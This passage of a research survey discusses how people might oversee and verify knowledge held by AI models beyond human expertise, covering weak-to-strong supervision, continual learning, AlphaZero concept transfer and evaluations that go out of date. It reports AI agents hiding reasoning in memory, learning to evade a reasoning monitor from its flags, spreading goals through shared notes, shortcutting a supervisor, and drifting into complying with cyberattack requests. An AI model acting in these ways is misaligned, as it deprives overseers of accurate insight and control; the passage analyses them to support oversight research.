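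Another test used sequences of computer commands that were mostly harmless, as they would be in a search for rare attacks. When at least 99% of the training examples were harmless, most methods ranked a harmless sequence above a malicious one at most 75% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The exception was a probe trained with correct labels on a much easier task, comparing sizes. It reached 87% with the larger of two models but only 67% with the smaller one. The larger model's result suggests that a supervisor may do better with reliable answers to easy questions than with no answers to the hard ones.

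The researchers also mixed solutions to mathematics problems with statements of political values, on which there is no agreed answer. The methods were about as confident about the values as about the mathematics. Supervisors need to know when a model has nothing to report, but when a question has no determined answer, these methods would often give them a confident one anyway.

### What the theory requires

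Theorists have worked out some conditions under which weak supervision is enough. In *A transfer learning framework for weak to strong generalization*, Somerstep, Maia Polo and colleagues (2025) treat supervision as pointing to a concept the strong model already has. They prove that fine-tuning directly on the weak supervisor's answers has basic limitations, and that refining those answers first can overcome them. Suppose a teacher with poor grammar writes polite letters as examples. A fluent model that trains on them directly may learn both the politeness and the mistakes. If it rewrites the letters first and trains on the new versions, it can learn the politeness and keep its own good grammar, provided it already understands what politeness is.

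Awano and Suzuki (2026), in *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, calculate how much such prior knowledge is worth. In their simplified model, an input x is a list of d numbers, and the correct score is a sum with one part per task:

r*(x) = Σₖ rₖ(θₖ · x)

Each part depends on the input only through one direction, θₖ, so learning a task means finding its direction. Awano and Suzuki assume that pretraining has narrowed the search to a space with s dimensions. The student then needs roughly s^(3/2) examples, however large the full input dimension d is. If d is a million and s is 100, that is about 1,000 examples, leaving aside constants and logarithms. Without this narrowing, the student would need at least about a million.

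They also assume that the supervisor has already found nearly the right direction. The theorem doesn't guarantee that the student will get closer to it than the supervisor did. But the student learns faster, and under further conditions it keeps its other abilities, which ordinary training on correct answers can damage.

An earlier measurement by Burns and colleagues fits the idea that weak labels bring out a concept. On some of their language tasks, linear probes trained on correct labels scored 72%. Fine-tuning the model first on the weak supervisor's flawed labels made the right answers easier to read from its internal activity, and the same kind of probe then scored 78%. Fine-tuning on correct labels gave 82%.

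The assumptions are hard to meet for a superhuman task. An engineer who can judge short programs may be able to point a model towards the idea of safe code, which pretraining has probably supplied. But there may be nobody who can point a model even roughly towards the cause of an unexplained disease, and it is unclear whether pretraining has narrowed the search.

### Asking for a better evaluator than anyone has

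Evaluation-conditioned training, which tells the model how good the oversight of each answer is, also has some results. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* reports two small trials. In one, a model judged whether a user had added two single-digit numbers correctly. The reward was 1 for rejecting a wrong sum and between 0.5 and 1.5 for wrongly agreeing with the user, and the prompt described how easily the evaluator was swayed. After training, the researchers described an evaluator who could not be swayed at all, a case the model had never encountered.

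Models trained without the descriptions accepted 47.9% of wrong sums, while models trained with them accepted 21.6%. Overall accuracy rose from 51.5% to 73.8%. But only six of the nine training runs learned to respond to the description, and the other three kept agreeing with the user. The test also went only slightly beyond the training data. Honesty earned more reward whenever the reward for wrongly agreeing was below 1, so the model had already seen many evaluators who favoured honesty. There are no such examples of an evaluator who understands physics that people don't.

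The other trial trained a model on politically slanted answers, each labelled with its slant, and then asked for unbiased ones. The model gave even-handed answers 64.8% of the time, compared with 49.8% when trained without the labels. The figure was 82.0% before this training, so the method undid only part of the damage from the slanted examples.

### Who has the answers

*Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Finke, Bhatnagar and colleagues, October 2026) released test models that hold knowledge their overseer lacks, so that researchers can try elicitation methods on them. Like all the experiments above, tests on these models depend on somebody knowing the answers. A method that drew out only what people already know could therefore get a perfect score on every one of these tests.

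Correct answers also help researchers design the methods. Burns and colleagues checked their weak-to-strong methods against correct labels many times during development, although they set aside their largest model and about half of the language tasks. In their experiments, students often improved at first and then began to copy their supervisor's mistakes. Stopping training at the best moment raised the PGR on language tasks by about 15 percentage points, but identifying that moment requires correct labels, which supervisors of a superhuman task would not have.

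A better test would apply these methods to experiments still in progress, and later compare the answers with the results and with what the model says when simply asked. That would show whether a method can draw out knowledge that no person had at the time. This test would not cover questions that never get a clear answer, such as whether an AI system is breaking the law in ways people wouldn't notice. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* warns that an inadequate method could go undetected on such questions until it failed catastrophically.

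## Overseeing knowledge gained after pretraining

Most elicitation methods described so far assume that a model doesn't change while people study it. If Silver and Sutton are right, many superhuman answers will come from models that are still learning, through reinforcement learning, experiments or work for their users. For example, an AI agent that has run a chemical reaction 3,000 times might learn that one catalyst fails in humid weather. This wasn't in its pretraining data, and its supervisors don't know it. They need to find out what the agent has learned and whether it is true.

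### Where the new knowledge is

Where to look for this knowledge depends on how the agent learns. *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories* (Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between systems that learn only within one session, those that write to an outside store such as a file, and those whose weights change after release.

If the lesson about the catalyst is in the weights, supervisors have no text to read. An update may change billions of numbers slightly, and no single one of them represents the catalyst. Supervisors can still fit probes to the model's internal activity and, if they kept the old version, compare its answers with the new one's. *Thomson* (2026), which describes a model made by training an existing one further, argues that tests of such models have to show what changed, and that only a broad set of tests will detect it. Undoing a change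 is harder. As Oxford AIGI's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) points out, operators can delete a harmful document from a store, but nobody knows how to reliably remove a harmful pattern from a model's weights. Restoring an old copy removes the pattern, but it also discards everything useful the model has learned since.

If the agent keeps notes in ordinary language, supervisors can read, search, correct and delete them. They can also remove one note and see whether the agent's behaviour changes. The post *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* adds that an honest agent could explain its past decisions better if it remembered them. But an agent that writes 2,000 words a day has 360,000 after six months, which would take a person about 24 hours to read, and a company may run thousands of agents. The notes may also leave out important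 information. "Use catalyst B on wet days" records a decision but not the evidence for it, and the agent may have picked up skills that it never wrote down. Some memory systems store numbers, which are harder to read than words, although each stored item may at least correspond to a particular piece of text.

An agent may also rely on a result that another agent holds. Questioning the first agent reveals only what the second passed on, so supervisors need the messages between them and access to the second agent. Agreement among agents can be misleading. If twenty agents avoid the catalyst because they all read the same mistaken note, their agreement adds no evidence beyond the note itself. Shared memory can spread goals as well as facts. The post on continual learning warns that an agent that wants long-term influence has a reason to pass this goal on to others, and that text files, though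 easier to inspect than weights, are also easier to copy.

For now, it is often more practical to keep new knowledge in text than to train it into a model's weights. *Continually Self-Improving AI* (Yang, 2026) says that a pretrained model needs a great deal of data to learn what is in a small, specialised set of documents, so Yang generates many varied texts from the documents and trains on those. *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) tested how much leading models improve with experience, separately from what they could already do. The systems often overfitted to what they had just seen or failed to reuse what they had learned. Keeping earlier experience in the prompt worked better than dedicated memory systems.

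Text may not be enough for the greatest discoveries. Steven Byrnes, quoted in the post on continual learning, argues that an AI would have to keep updating its weights, not just rely on its prompt, to invent whole new fields and then further fields that build on them. He also doubts that language models can do this at all.

### When human text has no word for it

Pretraining on human text helps supervisors a lot, because a model that has read about honesty or safe code probably has a concept that matches the word, and a few labels, even flawed ones, can pick it out. But there may be no word or labels for what a model learns from experience. For example, an agent running a chemical reaction might learn to recognise, from fifteen sensor readings, a state of the reaction that no chemist has ever distinguished. Chemists can ask the agent whether the next batch will fail, but they have no word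 for this state, so they don't know to ask about it, and nobody can label past batches by whether they were in it.

*Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that researchers could accurately read many human chess concepts from the internal activity of AlphaZero, a network that learned chess entirely from its own games. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) studied another network, which plays at grandmaster level. They could detect human concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy in its early layers, but with only 50% to 65% accuracy in the deeper layers, which contribute more to its playing strength. The deeper layers may use concepts that people lack. They may also encode familiar concepts in a form that the researchers' method cannot read, or drop the ones they no longer need.

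### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for concepts that AlphaZero has and people lack. People could not label these concepts, so the team used AlphaZero's preferences in place of human labels.

The researchers compared the line of play that AlphaZero preferred when it looked ahead with lines it rejected. Let zₜ⁺ be the network's internal activity t moves into the preferred line, and zₜ⁻ its activity at the same point in a rejected one. The researchers looked for a list of weights v, most of them zero, such that

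v · zₜ⁺ ≥ v · zₜ⁻ for every t

If some quantity inside the network is consistently higher along the preferred lines, v identifies it. That quantity may represent the plan's goal, such as getting pieces to better squares. For plans that prevent something, the team reversed the inequality.

This search produced many candidates, including ones that people already knew and ones that applied to only a single position. The team narrowed them down in three ways:

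- They searched in positions where two versions of AlphaZero, 75 rating points apart, disagreed about the best move. At that difference, the stronger version would score about 61% against the weaker one. The concepts were therefore likely to be ones that AlphaZero learned late in training.
- They kept only concepts that they could teach to a weaker network. The pupil was an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as its teacher in fewer than 20% of the positions illustrating the concept. They trained it on some of these positions and tested it on others. This requirement removed 97.6% of the candidates.
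- They kept only concepts that they could reconstruct better from the network's activity on AlphaZero's games than from its activity on human games. This removed another 27.1% of what was left.

Together, the last two steps left about 17 of every 1,000 candidates. Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried to learn some of the remaining concepts without being told what they were. Each first solved four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. They then studied the lines AlphaZero chose for those puzzles, and finally solved new puzzles based on the same concepts.

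| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

The share of puzzles solved rose from 25% to 47%. The grandmasters improved on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and got worse on 2. In one puzzle, AlphaZero's plan gives up the queen for a bishop and a knight to get a better long-term position, whereas players normally sacrifice a queen only for an immediate gain. Schut and colleagues could not say exactly what the puzzles for that puzzle's concept had in common, yet the grandmaster who studied the concept went from solving none of four puzzles to solving two of four. People may therefore be able to learn a concept from examples before anyone can put it into words.

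The study was small and had no comparison group of players who practised on other puzzles. The grandmasters may only have learned to look for stranger moves, although Schut and colleagues think players this experienced already do so.

The scoring method matters more to supervisors. The study counted a move as correct if AlphaZero chose it, so the scores show that the grandmasters came to agree with AlphaZero, not that AlphaZero was right. In chess this hardly matters, because AlphaZero's victories show that its moves are good. But chemists who learned to share an agent's judgement about a reaction would need other evidence that the judgement was sound. The study also kept only concepts that a weaker network could learn from a few examples, so it doesn't show whether people could learn the others.

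### Checking the finding

Supervisors don't always need to know what a model believes. If the chemists can test the catalyst on a wet day, they depend less on the agent to report honestly about it.

Formal proof checkers give the most certainty but cover the fewest claims. They work for mathematics and for properties of software that people can state exactly, and they can check a proof that nobody understands. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #196*, puts the first version of the Riemann proof at 17.4 million lines. At 30 seconds a line, someone working full time would need about 70 years to read it, and about four months for the shortened version. People still have to check that the formal statement means what they intended. They can do this for the Riemann hypothesis, but nobody can write down exactly what makes a drug safe or a company honest. A proof about a bridge can show that its design satisfies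 certain equations, but not that the steel behaves as the equations assume.

Somebody else can check a claim about the physical world by repeating the experiment, which is a good way to expose lucky results. If an agent tests 1,000 useless treatments and each has a 5% chance of looking effective, about 50 will. If somebody else retests those 50, about two or three will still look effective, and another retest will usually rule those out. Models may need this check more than people do, since the leading model in TasteVal rarely repeated an experiment.

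Repeating an experiment doesn't reveal a mistake that both experiments share. If the A-Lab had repeated its experiments with the same automated analysis, it would probably have misidentified the same materials. A result can also be correct only under the conditions of the experiment. For example, a method from Anthropic's research agents brought no clear improvement in a production-scale model. Supervisors also can't quickly repeat an experiment that takes years.

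Other chemists found the A-Lab's mistakes by re-examining its data, which they could do only because a record existed. A good record contains a plan written before the experiment and the raw measurements, preferably stored where the agent cannot change them. People can use it to check how many experiments the agent ran, which ones it left out, and whether it changed its measure of success halfway through. They can also find shortcuts like the one that let an Anthropic agent skip its weak supervisor. But the conclusion of a badly designed experiment can be wrong even if the record is complete. People also record only what they think to record, so they can't trace a failure to humidity if they logged only temperature.

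Supervisors can also ask for predictions before the results are in. This works for any question that will get a clear answer, even if nobody can follow the model's reasons. A model that is right 70% of the time has only about a 3.5% chance of getting 18 or more of 20 yes-or-no predictions right, so even a short list can help to tell a fairly good predictor from a very good one. Designing a protein to attach to a certain target amounts to predicting that it will. *OpenAI protein designs cross a threshold from prompt to lab* (Linford, 2026) cites OpenAI's report that 35 of 322 proteins GPT-6.2 helped design attached to their targets in the laboratory. Nearly nine in ten failed, but nobody had to understand the designs to find out which ones attached. The test did not cover whether the proteins would be safe or useful in a patient.

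Success on questions that can be checked quickly doesn't guarantee good answers to those that take much longer to check. After a model correctly predicts the results of 500 reactions that each take a day, its supervisors still won't know how far to trust its prediction of a reactor's state in thirty years. They also can't safely wait to check a prediction that something is harmless if a mistake would be irreversible.

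A model's written reasoning can show why it reached a conclusion, and supervisors who read it may notice a shortcut, a doubtful assumption or a plan to cheat before anyone acts on the answer. But it is better evidence about the model than about the world, since a flawless argument can start from a wrong measurement. It may also be incomplete. Greenblatt found that newer models can often combine two facts without writing down any steps, and memory could make the problem of hidden reasoning much worse. According to the post on continual learning, an agent that could write to and read from its memory without producing any words could hide reasoning of any length.

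Silver and Sutton think that human language is very unlikely to be the most efficient medium for thought, and that systems could discover better ones through experience. They acknowledge that this may make AI harder to interpret. An agent that keeps learning might also learn from the monitor that checks its reasoning. If it learns from which outputs the monitor flags, it is in effect training to evade the monitor, so developers would have to keep the monitor's flags from the agent.

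### Whether the critic sets the limit

Some people argue that reinforcement learning can improve a model only as far as its critic (whatever decides the reward) can judge. Suppose an engineer scores eight battery designs and gives them all the same mark because they look equally sensible, even though one is far better than any existing battery. Under GRPO, every design then has an advantage of zero, so the model learns nothing from the best one.

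Silver and Sutton reply that answers can be judged by their real-world consequences. If somebody builds the eight batteries and measures how long each lasts, the longest-lasting one earns the highest reward, even if nobody understands why it works. AlphaZero's critic was just the rules that decide who has won. So the claim about critics is true only if "critic" includes test equipment, proof checkers and the rules of a game. In that sense, a very simple critic can train a superhuman player.

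The limit then depends on what people can measure, and how soon. A month-long battery test will not detect a fault that causes fires after five years, and training may favour a design with that fault if it lasts longer in the test. Silver and Sutton expect people to correct flawed rewards as they go. They discuss a thought experiment in which a machine makes paperclips until it has used up the Earth's resources, and suggest that signs of human concern could change its goal before then. But someone would have to become concerned early enough, and Silver and Sutton concede that agents acting by themselves for long periods give people fewer opportunities to intervene.

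### Tests that go out of date

Evaluators usually test a model before its release and assume that users will get the same model. That assumption was still reasonable when Wilf-Townsend (2025), in *When AI Models Can Continually Learn*, wrote that a released model does not typically learn from its users. Researchers are now trying to change that. *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026) surveys methods for adapting a model at every stage from pretraining to use after release. Downes (2026), in *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, describes a November 2026 paper by Fan and colleagues about a language model that adjusts its own weights. The researchers tested the model by giving it a broken version of itself to repair. A repair is easier to score than new learning because the result can be compared with the original.

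Oxford AIGI gives the example of a coding assistant that refuses to help with cyberattacks when evaluators test it. After its release, some users object that they are security professionals, and many of them are. If the assistant learns from what satisfies users, it may start to comply whenever somebody objects. The evaluators' report was correct when they wrote it, but it would then no longer describe the assistant, even though nobody had attacked it. Developers who leave dangerous material out of a training corpus could also lose that protection, because a model that keeps learning can pick up the material later.

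Safety training can survive further training. In *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026), agents trained first for safety and then for helpfulness kept 84% of their safety gains. If each round of further training removed 16% of what was left, about 42% would remain after five rounds and 17% after ten, but the experiment doesn't show whether losses build up like this. Agents can also become safer with experience. *The Cold-Start Safety Gap in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that they are least safe at the start of a session and become substantially safer after 5 to 10 ordinary tasks. The usual safety tests present each threat in a fresh session, so they may misrepresent how safe an agent is after an hour of work, even though its weights haven't changed.

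Testing again after every update would solve the problem, but Pacchiardi and colleagues consider this infeasible for general-purpose systems that learn separately for each user. With a million users and one update a week for each, it would take 52 million rounds of testing a year. The researchers instead propose letting a system learn for a long time in a controlled environment before release, with pauses for testing. Developers could then use the results to train a monitor that forecasts how a released system will change. The forecasts might fail if small differences in experience grow until nobody can predict the outcome, as happens with the weather. They might also fail if a system can settle into any of several stable patterns of behaviour and the controlled environment doesn't bring out all of them.

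Developers could instead limit what a released model learns. Oxford AIGI suggests automatically retesting a model whenever it moves too far from its tested state, and keeping detailed logs of what it has learned. Nobody yet has a mature way to measure that distance, and a small change in the weights could matter more than a large one. The post on continual learning suggests holding back each update until a monitor has approved the output the model would learn from. Strict limits can also block useful learning, so *When Validation Stops Learning* (2026), a paper about testing each update before an agent adopts it, argues that evaluators should count the useful updates that a test rejects as well as the errors it lets through.

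According to the post on continual learning, companies might plausibly keep the models that learn most freely for internal use and regularly release fixed snapshots of them. Evaluators could test each snapshot in the usual way, but a model could gain new knowledge and use it inside the company for months before anyone tested a snapshot. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) had already criticised companies' safety policies for focusing on tests before public release.
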